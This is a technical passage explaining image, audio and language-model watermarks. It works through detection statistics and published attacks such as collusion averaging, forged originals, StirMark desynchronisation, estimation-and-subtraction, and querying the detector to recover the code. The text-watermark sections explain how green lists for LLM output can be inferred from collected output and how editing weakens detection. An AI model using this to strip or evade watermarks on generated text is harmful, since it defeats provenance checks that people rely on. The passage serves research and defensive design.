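| Printing, photocopying and scanning | 4.0 (7.0 after correction) |

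If the damage only adds an independent error of variance s² to each recovered number, the score should be about √(1,000/(1 + s²)). By that formula, the error has about the same power as the mark after JPEG compression at 10% quality, and about 60 times the mark's power after photocopying. A quarter of the picture should give roughly half the full score, or 16, close to the measured 14.6.

Dithering and photocopying produced the two weakest scores. Both had given the recovered numbers a non-zero average, and subtracting it doubled the dithering score. For the photocopy, Cox and colleagues also kept only the sign of each number. The photocopy's uncorrected score of 4.0 is too weak for a system that checks many pictures.

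### Customers who compare their copies

If a seller gives every customer a different code, a leaked copy identifies the leaker, but several customers may average their copies and leak the result. With five copies, the recovered list is the average of five independent codes. Its correlation with each code falls to a fifth, but its size also shrinks, so the score is √(1,000/5), or about 14. Cox and colleagues averaged five marked copies and found five clear peaks among the 1,000 codes. Five marks added to one picture in succession also left five peaks, for much the same reason. Without other damage, it would take about 28 copies to bring each score down to 6.

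Drawing the code from a normal distribution helps against customers who combine their copies. If the code consisted of +1s and −1s, five customers could remove most of it by taking the midpoint of the highest and lowest values of each coefficient. Wherever their copies differ, that midpoint is the original value. All five agree at only one coefficient in 16, so a sixteenth of each customer's code remains. With normally distributed numbers, the midpoint leaves a fifth of each customer's code, the same as averaging does.

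### Why the detector needs the original

Subtracting the original removes the host noise. A blind detector, which doesn't have the original, could instead correlate the magnitudes of the coefficients with the code, but the host would then contribute noise of about √(Σ vᵢ²) against a signal of αΣ|vᵢ|. The signal can be at most α√1,000 times the noise, so z would be at most 3.2, a tenth of the score with the original. Matching that score at the same strength would take at least 100,000 coefficients, and the test picture has only 65,536.

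The detector also uses the original to find which coefficients carry the mark. In the cropping test, Cox and colleagues filled in the missing three quarters of the image from the original.

But a detector of this kind is useless to someone who finds a picture and doesn't know which original to compare it with. It also lets a pirate invent an original. Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1998) describe this attack in *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems* and credit it to Craver and colleagues. The owner of a picture d publishes d + w. The pirate draws a second code w′, subtracts it from the published picture, and presents d + w − w′ as the true original. Subtracting this fake from the published picture leaves exactly w′. The owner's private original also appears to contain w′, because d − (d + w − w′) = w′ − w, which gives the pirate's code a score of about √(1,000/2), or 22. The owner gets the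 same score when testing the fake for w, so the scores can't be used to tell which original is real.

The score's normal distribution doesn't protect against this, because it assumes that the fake and the code are independent, and the pirate built the fake from the code. Craver and colleagues proposed rules for embedding that nobody can run backwards in this way. Petitcolas and colleagues prefer that owners register or timestamp their pictures.

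### An embedder that takes account of the host

A blind detector cannot subtract the host, but the embedder knows the host exactly. Cox, Miller and McKellips argued in *Watermarking as Communications with Side Information* (1999) that embedders should use that knowledge, an approach called *informed embedding*.

In the 1,023-pixel example from the first section, where the host has a standard deviation of 10, the host's own correlation score h has a standard deviation of about 0.31 across pictures. An embedder that adds the same strength α to every picture gets a score of α + h, so a picture with a low h may fall below the threshold. An informed embedder computes h first, then adds just enough strength to reach the threshold. With a threshold of five standard deviations, or 1.56, a picture with h = 0.4 needs a strength of 1.16 and one with h = −0.4 needs 1.96. Every marked picture then passes,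 though later damage can lower its score. A fixed strength of about 1.59, which uses the same average power, would miss 46% of the pictures.

Informed embedding does not reduce false positives. Unmarked pictures still vary by 0.31, so the threshold must stay the same. In practice, an embedder would also aim above the threshold to leave a margin for compression and other damage.

In theory, an embedder can do much better. Costa proved in 1983, in *Writing on Dirty Paper*, that if the interference and the remaining noise are both Gaussian, a transmitter that knows the interference in advance can send as much information as if there were none. *Quantisation index modulation*, which Chen and Wornell introduced in the late 1990s, is a practical step towards this result. The embedder might move a score to the nearest even multiple of 0.5 to write a 0 and to the nearest odd multiple to write a 1.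 It never has to move the score by more than 0.5, however strong the host is. Unmarked pictures also have scores near these multiples, so a single score is no evidence of a mark. The detector has to read a string of bits and check whether the embedder would have written it.

### Small distortions that misalign the code

All of these calculations assume that the detector has the correct position of each number in the code. Petitcolas and colleagues showed that very small changes can break this assumption. They first cut a sound recording into chunks of 500 samples and deleted or duplicated one random sample in each. After some filtering, the change was almost inaudible, even in classical music.

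Each edit shifts everything after it by one place, forwards or backwards at random, so the misalignment follows a random walk. Chips contribute to the score only where the misalignment is zero. On average, about 21% of chips contribute over ten chunks and about 7.5% over 100 chunks, which is a little more than a second of CD-quality sound. At 7.5%, a watermark with a z-score of 25 would fall to about 2.

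The same attack worked on images. In a demonstration of the commercial system SysCoP, Petitcolas and colleagues deleted some columns of pixels and duplicated others to keep the width the same. The software had reported a valid watermark with full confidence before the change, but it found none afterwards.

They then wrote StirMark, a program that imitates careful printing and scanning. It stretches, shears, shifts and rotates a picture by amounts too small to notice. It can also bend the picture slightly towards the middle, add a fine ripple to the pixel positions, and finish with moderate JPEG compression. Most commercial watermarks of the day failed on pictures altered this way.

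The distortion also defeated the mark of Cox and colleagues. With 1,000 coefficients and α = 0.1, the score for one photograph fell from 21.08 to 3.74, well below the decision threshold. The distortion shifts the wave patterns, so subtracting the original no longer cancels the host image. A 20% change in a coefficient leaves an error twice the typical size of the mark.

A detector that has the original can align the suspect picture with it before subtracting. Cox and colleagues did a simple version of this when they enlarged the shrunken picture to its old size. A blind detector has to search for the alignment or use a code that the distortion leaves intact. For rotation and resizing, Ó Ruanaidh and Pereira proposed the Fourier–Mellin transform. It first discards the picture's position, then describes each point of the frequency spectrum by its angle and the logarithm of its distance from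 the centre. Rotating the picture adds a constant to every angle, and resizing it adds a constant to every logarithm, so a sliding correlator can find both as shifts. But StirMark bends different parts of the picture differently, so no single shift can undo it.

A website can also evade detection without changing any pixels, by cutting a marked picture into tiles that the browser displays side by side. Visitors see the whole picture, but a program searching the web for watermarks downloads each tile separately. With 100 tiles, each has a hundredth of the pixels and therefore a tenth of the z-score, so a z-score of 25.6 falls to 2.6. To test the whole picture, the program would have to assemble the page as a browser does.

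### An audio system built to stay aligned

In *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking of Audio Signals*, Microsoft researchers Kirovski and Malvar (2003) describe a blind audio watermark designed to withstand such distortions. Their method divides a recording into short blocks, measures the loudness of each frequency in each block, and slightly raises or lowers that loudness according to a code of ±1 chips. It uses only frequencies between 200 Hz and 2 kHz.

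They keep the chips aligned by repeating each one. In one arrangement, each chip covers five neighbouring frequencies and nine consecutive blocks, 45 values in all, but the detector reads only the central three by five. The recording can therefore slip by one frequency step or two blocks in either direction, and the detector still reads the right chip. This handles fluctuations in speed and pitch of up to about 1%. For larger constant changes, the detector tries a grid of stretched and compressed versions of the code, 105 in a typical set-up. For a false positive rate of one in a million, trying 105 versions instead of one raises the threshold only from 4.75 to about 5.6.

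Kirovski and Malvar also reduce the noise from the host by subtracting the smooth outline of each block's spectrum before correlating. The mark flips between plus and minus too quickly to be part of that outline, so the subtraction leaves most of it intact while cutting the host's variance by a factor of almost four. Without this step, a detector would need nearly four times as many values for the same z-score.

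They tested the system on 80 clips of 15 seconds each, with MP3 compression, added noise, echoes and speed changes, and recorded no errors. Each watermark spanned about 11 seconds of sound. They also ran a marked jazz recording through the 46 attacks of an audio version of StirMark. Only one attack lowered the correlation much, and it left the recording almost unrecognisable. These results are a strong answer to the desynchronisation attack of 1998, although the StirMark test used only one piece of music.

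### Estimating the mark and subtracting it

Repetition also helps an attacker, who can average the 45 copies of a chip just as the detector can average its 15. Even without repetition, an attacker may be able to estimate a mark from the marked signal alone if the mark looks different enough from the host.

Su and Girod worked out the best attack of this kind among simple filters. The attacker doesn't know the code but knows roughly how much power the mark (Pw) and the host (Px) have at each frequency. The best linear estimate of the mark, called the *Wiener* estimate, is the marked signal multiplied at each frequency by Pw/(Pw + Px). The estimate is half the signal where the two powers are equal, and about 1% of it where the host has 100 times the mark's power. The attacker then subtracts the estimate, or some multiple of it, from the marked signal.

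An example shows the effect on the correlation score. Suppose a picture's host power is 199.5 at the lower half of the frequencies and 0.5 at the upper half, for an average of 100. One designer uses a *white* mark of power 1, which is spread evenly over all frequencies, as a random ±1 code in the pixels is. Another designer uses the same total power but gives the mark the same spectral shape as the host, with 1.995 at the low frequencies and 0.005 at the high ones.

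| | White mark | Mark shaped like the host |
|---|---|---|
| Score left after subtracting the estimate once | 66% | 99% |
| Multiple of the estimate that brings the expected score to zero | 3 | 101 |
| Error in the picture at that point, relative to the host's power | 2% | 100% |

The white mark is easy to remove. It is stronger than the host at high frequencies, so the attacker finds most of it there. Subtracting three times the estimate also cancels the low-frequency part of the score, and the result is only a little worse than the marked picture, which already had an error of 1%. With the shaped mark, the estimate is just a faint copy of the whole marked picture. The attacker has to subtract 101 times that copy to bring the score to zero, which erases the picture completely.

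Su and Girod proved that, for a given power, a mark resists this attack best when its spectrum is proportional to the host's. They also tried the attack on a well-known test photograph of a cameraman, using a white mark and a mark shaped to match the picture's spectrum, each a thousandth as strong as the picture. After an attack that brought the expected score to zero, the picture with the white mark still looked good, while the one with the shaped mark was an almost perfectly flat grey.

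The mark of Cox and colleagues comes close to this ideal, because it changes each chosen coefficient in proportion to its size. But a shaped mark is much harder for a blind detector to find. In the example above, a detector that weights each frequency optimally would get a z-score ten times as high from the white mark as from the shaped one, if nobody had attacked either. However, the white mark is easiest to detect at high frequencies, and an attacker can also pick it out most easily there.

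The proof covers only attacks by filtering and added noise, against a detector that doesn't adapt. If each ±1 chip is repeated, an attacker can do better by averaging all its copies and taking the sign as a guess. If the mark is 1.5 dB strong and the host still varies by 4 dB after averaging, both within the range that Kirovski and Malvar consider, the attacker guesses about 65% of the chips correctly. Subtracting the guessed chips lowers the score where the guess is right and raises it where the guess is wrong, so the expected score falls by only 29% of the amount subtracted. To bring it to zero, the attacker must subtract about 5.1 dB, more than three times the strength of the mark.

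Kirovski and Malvar found that the detector can partly reverse such an attack. The attacker has moved every value by 5.1 towards zero, and often past it. A received value of −1 was therefore originally either 4.1 or −6.1, and 4.1 is more likely because values near zero are more common. Since the size of the shift is unknown, the detector tries several. To defeat it, the attacker must add more noise, and Kirovski and Malvar put the total at more than 6 dB, which many listeners might not accept. However, achieving a very low false positive rate under this attack would require a watermark spanning about 80 seconds of music instead of 11, and they concede that a watermark that long is hard to keep synchronised.

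Their Microsoft colleagues Venkatesan and Jakubowski were less optimistic, writing in *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking* that the audio scheme performs excellently against ordinary signal processing but fails against estimation attacks.

### Learning the code by querying the detector

An attacker with access to a working detector can determine the watermark's chips instead of estimating them. Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, studied a method that needs only yes or no answers. For example, with a picture of 65,535 chips, a mark of one grey level and a threshold of 0.16, the attacker first fades the picture towards a uniform grey until the detector only just detects the mark. Raising a single pixel by 20 levels then changes the correlation score by 20/65,535, or about 0.0003, upwards if the pixel's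 chip is +1 and downwards if it is −1. If the score was close enough to the threshold, the answer switches to no for a −1 and stays yes for a +1. The attacker restores the pixel and repeats the test on the next one.

After a few queries to find the threshold, the attacker needs only one query per chip to recover the code. At a hundredth of a second per query, this takes about 11 minutes. The attack works whether the code came from a shift register or a cryptographic generator, because the attacker measures the chips rather than predicting them. The attacker can then subtract the code to remove the mark, or add it to another picture to forge one.

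Later work made the attack faster and more general. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) presents a non-iterative version with a bound of n + 1. *The blind Newton sensitivity attack* (Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González, 2006) requires no knowledge of how the detector works and uses its yes-or-no outputs to remove and forge marks. In BOWS, a public contest to remove a watermark from images while preserving as much image quality as possible, Westfeld (2006) found two methods that worked, one of them a specialised sensitivity attack.

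An obvious defence is to limit the number of queries. If a detector answered only 40 a day, the simple attack would take 25 days for a code of 1,000 numbers and four and a half years for one of 65,535.

Venkatesan and Jakubowski instead changed the detector so that it picks many random subsets of the marked coefficients, computes a correlation for each subset, and reports the median. They tested it against an attacker who sets a few coefficients to huge values, tries every combination of signs, and looks for a strong response. With an ordinary detector, guessing ten signs correctly gives a score high enough to count as a watermark. But each of their 500 subsets contained only 1.25% of the coefficients, so ten altered coefficients affect about 12% of the subsets and barely move the median. In their tests, the median stayed close to 0, compared with about 0.75 for marked pictures.

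The attacker has to affect about half the subsets, which takes around 55 coefficients. This agrees with Venkatesan and Jakubowski's observation that 32 correct signs brought the median to the edge of a false detection and that complete success needed 64 to 128. Since the attacker learns nothing until all the signs are right, finding even 32 of them could take 2³² queries, or about four billion.

A detector can also watch for suspicious queries, because the attack depends on pictures very near the threshold and ordinary pictures are seldom that close. Barni, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues (2014), in *Are you threatening me?*, found that a few queries are enough to recognise an attack in progress. Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues (2015), in *On the effectiveness of meta-detection for countering oracle attacks in watermarking*, revisited a limitation of that analysis, its assumption about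 where the queries come from. An attacker whose queries are mixed with those of many honest users is presumably harder to spot.

None of this helps if the public can take the detector apart, as with a watermark that every DVD player has to recognise. A detector that correlates with a fixed code has to contain that code. Several researchers therefore proposed giving the embedder and the detector different keys, by analogy with public-key cryptography. Miller, in *Is Asymmetric Watermarking Necessary or Sufficient?*, objects that an attacker doesn't need the embedder's key and can instead find the nearest picture that the detector rejects. For the picture with 65,535 chips, that means subtracting about 84% of the mark, which lowers the score from 1 to the threshold of 0.16 and leaves a picture closer to the original than the marked one was. Miller could imagine detectors for which finding such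 a picture would be infeasible, but knew of none. Petitcolas and colleagues had concluded that, short of a breakthrough, a mark that anyone can check must rely either on tamper-resistant hardware or on a central service that keeps the detector private.

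## Text watermarks that favour a keyed list of words

Raising a pixel's brightness from 120 to 121 makes no noticeable difference to a viewer, but changing a single word can alter a sentence's meaning or spoil its grammar. Early text watermarks swapped synonyms or rearranged sentences in finished documents, and according to Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, the strong ones significantly degraded the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues instead use the random choices a language model makes as it generates text. Their method makes some of the possible next tokens more likely, and a secret key determines which ones.

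### Green and red tokens

The method has two main settings. The first, γ, is the share of the vocabulary that the software favours at each step, and the second, δ, is how strongly it favours that share. To write one token, the software does the following:

1. It takes the previous h tokens (the watermark's context window) and runs them through a hash function together with the key. The result is a number that looks random but is always the same for the same tokens and key.
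2. It starts a pseudorandom generator from that number and uses it to colour a share γ of the vocabulary green and the rest red.
3. It adds δ to the scores that the language model has given to the green tokens.
4. It converts all the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random.

A token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, so adding δ multiplies the weight of every green token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 for δ = 2. In the earlier example, the model continued "The soup was" with "hot" (0.40), "cold" (0.25), "delicious" (0.10) or one of many other tokens (0.25 in all). If "cold", "delicious" and half of the others are green, the green tokens have a combined probability of 0.475, which the watermark raises to 0.87. "Cold" rises from 0.25 to 0.46, and "hot" drops from 0.40 to 0.10. Either word makes a sensible sentence, so a reader has no reason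 to be suspicious. The next token has a different context window and therefore a new green list, which may well include "hot".

Kirchenbauer and colleagues start from a stricter version that bans red tokens. With half the vocabulary on the green list (γ = 0.5), someone who doesn't know the lists would avoid red for T tokens with probability 1/2^T, so a very short text is enough to detect the mark. But the ban might rule out "Obama" straight after "Barack". Adding a finite δ to the green tokens' logits instead avoids this, because a token that the model is nearly certain of is usually chosen even when it is red.

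The detector needs the key and the text, but not the language model. It recomputes the colour of each token from the tokens before it and counts the green ones. In unmarked text each token is green with probability γ, so among T tokens the number of green ones, G, has an average of γT and a variance of Tγ(1 − γ). The z-score is therefore

z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, γ is 0.5, and the detector counts 130 green tokens. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. So z = 30/7.07, or about 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

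### The count as a correlation score

This count is the correlation score of the first section in another form. Write +1 for a green token and −1 for a red one. The sum over the text is G − (T − G) = 2G − T, and the average is 2G/T − 1, which is 0.3 in the example. In unmarked text with γ = 0.5, each term is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it has a standard deviation of σ = 1. The earlier formula z = α√N/σ then gives 0.3 × √200, or 4.2 again. (If γ isn't 0.5, the terms no longer average zero in unmarked text. The detector has to subtract their mean, just as the image detector subtracts the average brightness.)

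This mark is much stronger relative to its host than the one in the picture. Its power is 0.3², or about 1/11, of the host noise power, compared with 1/100 for a picture mark of one grey level. The text mark has to be stronger because a page of text has only a few hundred tokens, while even a small picture has tens of thousands of pixels.

The host noise also has a different source: it comes from the key, much as the randomness in Cox and colleagues' test came from drawing the code. The key determines each token's colour independently of who wrote the text or how. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore expect false positives to be improbable whatever a person's writing habits. They contrast this with detectors that look for a machine-like style, which may wrongly flag text by non-native speakers. The argument holds as long as every token gets a fresh random colour, but repeated phrases break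 that condition.

### A code that moves with the text

An image detector that is misaligned by one chip detects almost nothing. In these text watermarks, however, the code at each token depends only on the h tokens before it, so a detector can score a passage quoted from the middle of an essay, except for the passage's first h tokens, whose context is incomplete. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues call this self-synchronisation in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023).

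Suppose someone inserts a word halfway through the 200-token text, and h is 1. The new token has a random colour, and so does the token after it, because its predecessor has changed. The other 199 tokens keep their colours, and the expected z-score falls from 4.24 to 4.21. The same kind of insertion halved the score of the image code. The detector also does not need to search for an alignment, so it avoids the higher threshold that a search requires.

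A longer window (larger h) makes the watermark harder to detect after heavy editing. A token keeps its colour only if it and all h tokens before it survive. If someone replaces 30% of the tokens at random, that holds for 0.7², or 49%, of positions when h = 1, but for only 0.7⁵, or 17%, when h = 4. Fernandez and colleagues tested this with a strong watermark (δ = 4) and a threshold meant to give one false positive in 100,000. They detected 88% of texts with either window before the replacements, but 58% with h = 1 and 14% with h = 4 afterwards.

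A short window is easier to reverse-engineer, however, much as a short shift register is. With h = 1, the word "the" always produces the same green list, so an attacker can collect a large amount of the model's output and note which words follow "the" unusually often. Mapping all the lists takes on the order of V^(h+1) tokens, where V is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion for h = 1, though an attacker would learn the lists that follow common words much sooner. For h = 2 it is 125 trillion. Setting h = 0 gives a single green list for the whole text, a scheme known as Unigram in lectures at UC San Diego. Edits then can't change the colours of the remaining words, but the single list is also the easiest to learn. Short windows also make the model favour the same word combinations repeatedly, which Fernandez and colleagues found could make the output unusable.

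Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) soften this trade-off in a follow-up paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, by hashing each of the previous h tokens separately and using only the smallest result. If h is 4 and an edit removes two of the four tokens, the smallest value stays the same half the time, whereas hashing the four tokens together would have given a new list every time. They also let a token's colour depend on the token itself, which makes the lists harder for an outsider to work out.

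### How much choice the model has

The watermark can influence the choice of a word only when the model gives more than one word a meaningful probability. The table compares three cases for γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, averaged over all the ways the key could colour the vocabulary.

| Model's probabilities for the next token | Chance that the token is green | Tokens needed for an expected z of 4 |
|---|---|---|
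| Many tokens, all about equally likely | 88% | 28 |
| Two tokens at 50% each | 69% | 110 |
| One token at 99%, the rest spread over many | 51.8% | 13,000 |

In the first case, about half of the probability is on green words before the watermark is applied. Multiplying that half by 7.4 raises the chance of a green word to 7.4/8.4, or 88%. The third case might be the word after "The capital of France is". The result is green almost every time if "Paris" is green, but only 3.6% of the time if "Paris" is red. The average is 51.8%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A text of 13,000 such tokens would fill a long pamphlet.

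Kirchenbauer and colleagues turn this into a general guarantee, using a measure that they call spike entropy. For a probability distribution p it is

S = Σ pₖ/(1 + cpₖ),

where c depends on γ and δ and is 0.76 at these settings. S is 0.57 when one token is certain and close to 1 when very many are equally likely. The expected share of green tokens is at least 0.88 × S, averaged over the text. For a certain token that comes to 0.88 × 0.57 = 0.5, which is no signal at all.

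The method was tested on about 500 continuations of news-like web texts, each around 200 tokens long, written by a small open model. The average S was 0.807, which guarantees an average of about 142 green tokens. The measured average was 159.5, which gives a z-score of about 8.4. A threshold of 4 caught 98.4% of the texts, and all the misses were in the quarter with the lowest entropy. In one missed text, the model had continued a sports report full of dates and time zones (z = 2.4). In another, it had reproduced part of an interview from memory, almost word for word (z = −1.1).

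The watermark is easier to detect in news-like prose than in chat answers. Fernandez and colleagues gave 1,000 ordinary requests to a chat model and scored about 150 tokens of each answer, using a threshold of one false positive in 100,000. With h = 1, they detected 41% of the answers at δ = 2, 77% at δ = 3 and 88% at δ = 4. Short factual answers are even harder to detect. In the follow-up by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, one chat model's answers to trivia questions had an average z-score of 0.5 with the basic watermark and 1.0 with the more elaborate hash, compared with −0.1 for unmarked answers. Program code had the lowest scores of the kinds of text they tried, probably because its syntax leaves little freedom in the choice of tokens.

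Better engineering can't fully remove this limit, and theorists now include it in their definitions. The definition in lecture notes from MIT (2026) requires reliable detection only when the entropy is above a stated threshold. Longer answers often have plenty of entropy. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* (2026) that nearly every output is one sample from an exponentially large number of about equally good alternatives.

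Most texts contain both open choices and forced tokens. In a 200-token text with half of each, the open half adds an average excess of 76 to the ±1 sum, and the forced half adds only noise. The z-score is then 76/√200, or 5.4. Leaving out the forced tokens would raise it to 76/√100, or 7.6, but the detector would need a language model to identify which tokens were forced.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) weights each token by its estimated entropy when detecting Meta's text watermark, which uses keyed random numbers instead of green lists. The detector runs the text through a language model to estimate the entropy. Without weights, the typical marked text had a score that unmarked text would reach about once in 60,000 tries. Weights from a small compressed model made that one in 1.6 million, and weights from the large model that had written the text made it one in 160 million.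 Weighting seems practical, since a small model gets a good part of the gain, but having to run a model takes away some of the simplicity that made the green-list method attractive.

### What the bias costs

The watermark can also cause errors on forced tokens. Without the watermark, the model in the example names a capital other than Paris 1% of the time. At δ = 2, this error rate rises to 4.1% when "Paris" is red and falls to 0.6% when it is green. The average is 2.3%, more than double the rate without the watermark.

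In practice the losses seem small but real. Fernandez and colleagues gave three sizes of LLaMA model six tests in general knowledge, mathematics and programming. With green lists at δ = 1 and h = 1, the average score fell from 20.5 to 19.1 for the smallest model, from 25.3 to 24.0 for the middle one, and from 32.6 to 32.2 for the largest. Larger models lost less, perhaps because their probabilities are better and a small change does less damage. But a δ of 1 is hardly usable, since in the same paper the detector caught only 2% of chat answers at this setting. Settings that work would presumably lower the scores further.

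Later designers have largely tried to avoid this bias. Sander and colleagues say that green lists distort the model's output, and they cite a large comparison in which a watermark based on keyed random draws gave a much better balance of quality and detectability. The watermark that Anthropic uses in Claude also changes only the source of the randomness, not the model's probabilities.

### When a text repeats itself

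The formula for z treats every token as an independent coin toss. But the key, the context window and the token itself determine a token's colour. If "Barack Obama" occurs ten times in an article and h is 1, "Obama" has the same colour after "Barack" all ten times. The formula counts this single toss as ten, so if "Obama" happens to be green, it adds ten green tokens to the count instead of one.

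A 200-token song might consist of one 50-token verse sung four times. The count G is then four times the count for a single verse, so with γ = 0.5 its standard deviation is 4 × √12.5, or about 14.1, twice the 7.07 that the formula gives. The doubled spread raises the false positive rate at a threshold of 4 to about 1 in 44, as with the image watermark whose chips each covered four nearly equal pixels. In text the error also persists, because testing the song again with the same key gives the same result.

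Fernandez and colleagues show a much more extreme case, an unmarked text that begins with a sentence about a genus of insects and continues with a long run of repeated formatting tokens. With γ = 0.25 and h = 2, the detector calculated the probability of such a score as 10⁻²¹, equivalent to a z of about 9.5. Any threshold low enough to catch ordinary marked text would also have flagged this text.

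Earlier studies tested their false positive rates on only around 500 unmarked texts, too few to reveal an error rate much below one in several hundred. Fernandez and colleagues took 100,000 passages of 256 tokens from Wikipedia in many languages and tested each with ten keys, for a million tests per setting. False positives were much more frequent than the z-score formula predicts, especially at strict thresholds. Longer context windows reduced them, because long strings of tokens repeat less often. However, the researchers estimate that the window length h would have to be much greater than 8, and such a watermark would hardly survive editing.

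The first of their two corrections replaces the bell curve with the exact binomial distribution, which gives the probability of G or more green tokens among T. For 130 green tokens out of 200, the probability changes only slightly, from one in 90,000 to about one in 75,000. The correction matters more for short texts and small green lists. In the opening illustration of the original paper, 28 of 36 tokens are green with γ = 0.25, when chance would give nine. Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the probability at 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, but the binomial formula gives 5 × 10⁻¹¹, nearly a thousand times as much. Either figure is strong evidence that the text is watermarked, but an error of that kind close to the threshold would produce false accusations.

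The second correction is to score a token only the first time it follows a given context window, so a repeated "Barack Obama" counts only once. The original paper proposed this rule but did not measure its effect. With both corrections, the measured false positive rates matched the theoretical ones for every context window except h = 0, where they remained slightly too high. A million tests can confirm a rate of one in 100,000 fairly well, since they should produce about ten false positives. At a rate of one in a million, the expected number is one, so the guarantee at that rate rests mainly on the theory.

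Kirchenbauer and colleagues reached a similar result in their follow-up. For a false positive rate of one in 1,000, the bell curve gives a threshold of 3.09, but very short texts needed one closer to 4. As the texts grew longer, the threshold settled near 3.09 if the detector skipped repeats, but stayed above it otherwise.

A detector loses little evidence by skipping repeats, because a repeated phrase tends to have low entropy and its later copies carry hardly any signal. A pseudorandom collision occurs when the same context window recurs and produces the same random values. In *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical argument for skipping these repeats. They divide a text into the smallest groups of tokens that are independent of one another and look for the score that performs best in the worst case. For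 one widely used watermark based on keyed random numbers, the best score uses only one value from each group of identical values, as a detector does when it discards repeats.

Their proof doesn't cover green lists, but the structure is much the same. Two different tokens that follow the same context window have almost independent colours, because knowing the colour of one of 50,000 tokens reveals almost nothing about another's. The detector can therefore count both and needs to drop only exact repeats. But Cai and colleagues also studied a watermark in which different tokens after the same context remain dependent, and its best detector has to score them jointly.

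In their simulations, 15% to 20% of each text was repeated, and detectors set to a false positive rate of 1% produced about 3%. After they removed the repeats, the rate was close to 1%. On 2,000 human-written texts it was mostly between 0.6% and 1.4%, about the variation expected by chance with so few texts. Sander and colleagues ran a larger check on a million Wikipedia passages, also without repeats, and the false positive rate of their standard test matched the theoretical rate down to about one in 10,000. These two checks used watermarks other than green lists, but they support the same rule. The UC San Diego slides list removing duplicates as an optional step, but given these results it should be standard.

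A designer can also set the threshold from real unmarked text instead of the formula. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) does this for a green-list watermark built into mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many subnetworks for each token. For each source of unmarked text, it sets the threshold so that 99% of about 1,000 samples score below it. On new texts, the false positive rates averaged between 0.4% and 1.3%, depending on the source, and the detector found 92.5% of marked texts from 300 tokens each. This method automatically accounts for any repetition in the samples. But 1,000 samples are too few to set a threshold for a false positive rate of one in 100,000, and kinds of text missing from the samples may score differently.

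## Text watermarks that follow a fixed secret sequence

A green-list detector works out the code at each token from the tokens just before it. A designer can instead fix one long secret sequence in advance, as in spread-spectrum radio. The first token follows the first element of the sequence, the second token follows the second, and so on. This is the closest text counterpart of an m-sequence watermark, and the detector must synchronise with the sequence, as a radio receiver must.

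### A thought experiment with 1,023 words

An imaginary system illustrates the problem. It splits a language model's vocabulary at random into two halves and uses a 1,023-chip m-sequence to steer 1,023 word choices. When the chip is +1, the software makes words from the first half more likely, and when it is −1, words from the second half. If 65% of the words agree with their chips, there are 665 agreements and 358 disagreements, and the score is the difference, 307. In unmarked text, the score would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about √1,023, or 32, so z is about 9.6.

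The text's starting position in the sequence is unknown, so the detector tries all 1,023 shifts. Keeping the false positive rate to one in a million across all these shifts requires a threshold of 6.0, the same as for pictures. The intact text scores well above this threshold.

If someone deletes one word halfway through the text, the 511 words before the gap still match the sequence at the old shift, but the 511 words after it match one shift further on. The single peak of 9.6 splits into two peaks of about 4.8, both below the threshold of 6.0. One of them still exceeds the threshold by chance in about one text in five, but the detector misses the watermark in the rest.

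Ten evenly spaced deletions split the text into eleven stretches of about 92 words, each with its own peak of about 0.9. The largest of 1,023 chance scores is typically above 3, so the detector cannot distinguish these peaks from chance, although the editor removed only 1% of the words. The score for a green-list watermark of the same strength with a context window of one token would fall only from 9.6 to about 9.4.

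Kordi Boroujeny, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Bit Distortion-Free Watermarking for Large Language Models*, reject a code that depends on token position, warning that removing one word can make detection useless. They derive their code from the preceding five tokens instead.

The evidence is still there after the deletions, though. The eleven stretches match at eleven successive shifts, and a detector that skipped one chip at each gap would recover a z of about 9.5. It would have to find the gaps first, and there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose which ten chips are missing. Some of those choices will fit an unmarked text well by accident. Even from a single starting point, the best fit for unmarked text is typically around 5 standard deviations, whereas a comparison that doesn't allow for deletions would average 0. A detector that allows for them can therefore still find the mark,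 but with a much smaller margin.

### Aaronson's sampling rule

Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, built a text watermark with a flexible detector of this kind. Each element of their secret sequence is a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for every token in the vocabulary. Using a rule from Scott Aaronson, the software writes the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability and r is its secret number.

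Here is how that could turn out after "The soup was", if all the other tokens score lower:

| Token | Probability p | Secret number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| cold | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| delicious | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

The next token is "cold". If the numbers are random, the chance that "cold" is chosen is exactly 25%, which is its probability in the model. The token with the largest r^(1/p) is the one with the smallest −ln(r)/p. If r is uniformly random, −ln(r) is distributed like the waiting time for an event that happens once a minute on average, and −ln(r)/p like the waiting time for an event that happens p times a minute on average. The probabilities add up to 1, so the events for all the tokens together happen once a minute on average, and a quarter of them are for "cold". The first event therefore has a 25% chance of being for "cold". Unlike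 a green list, this watermark doesn't change the model's probabilities.

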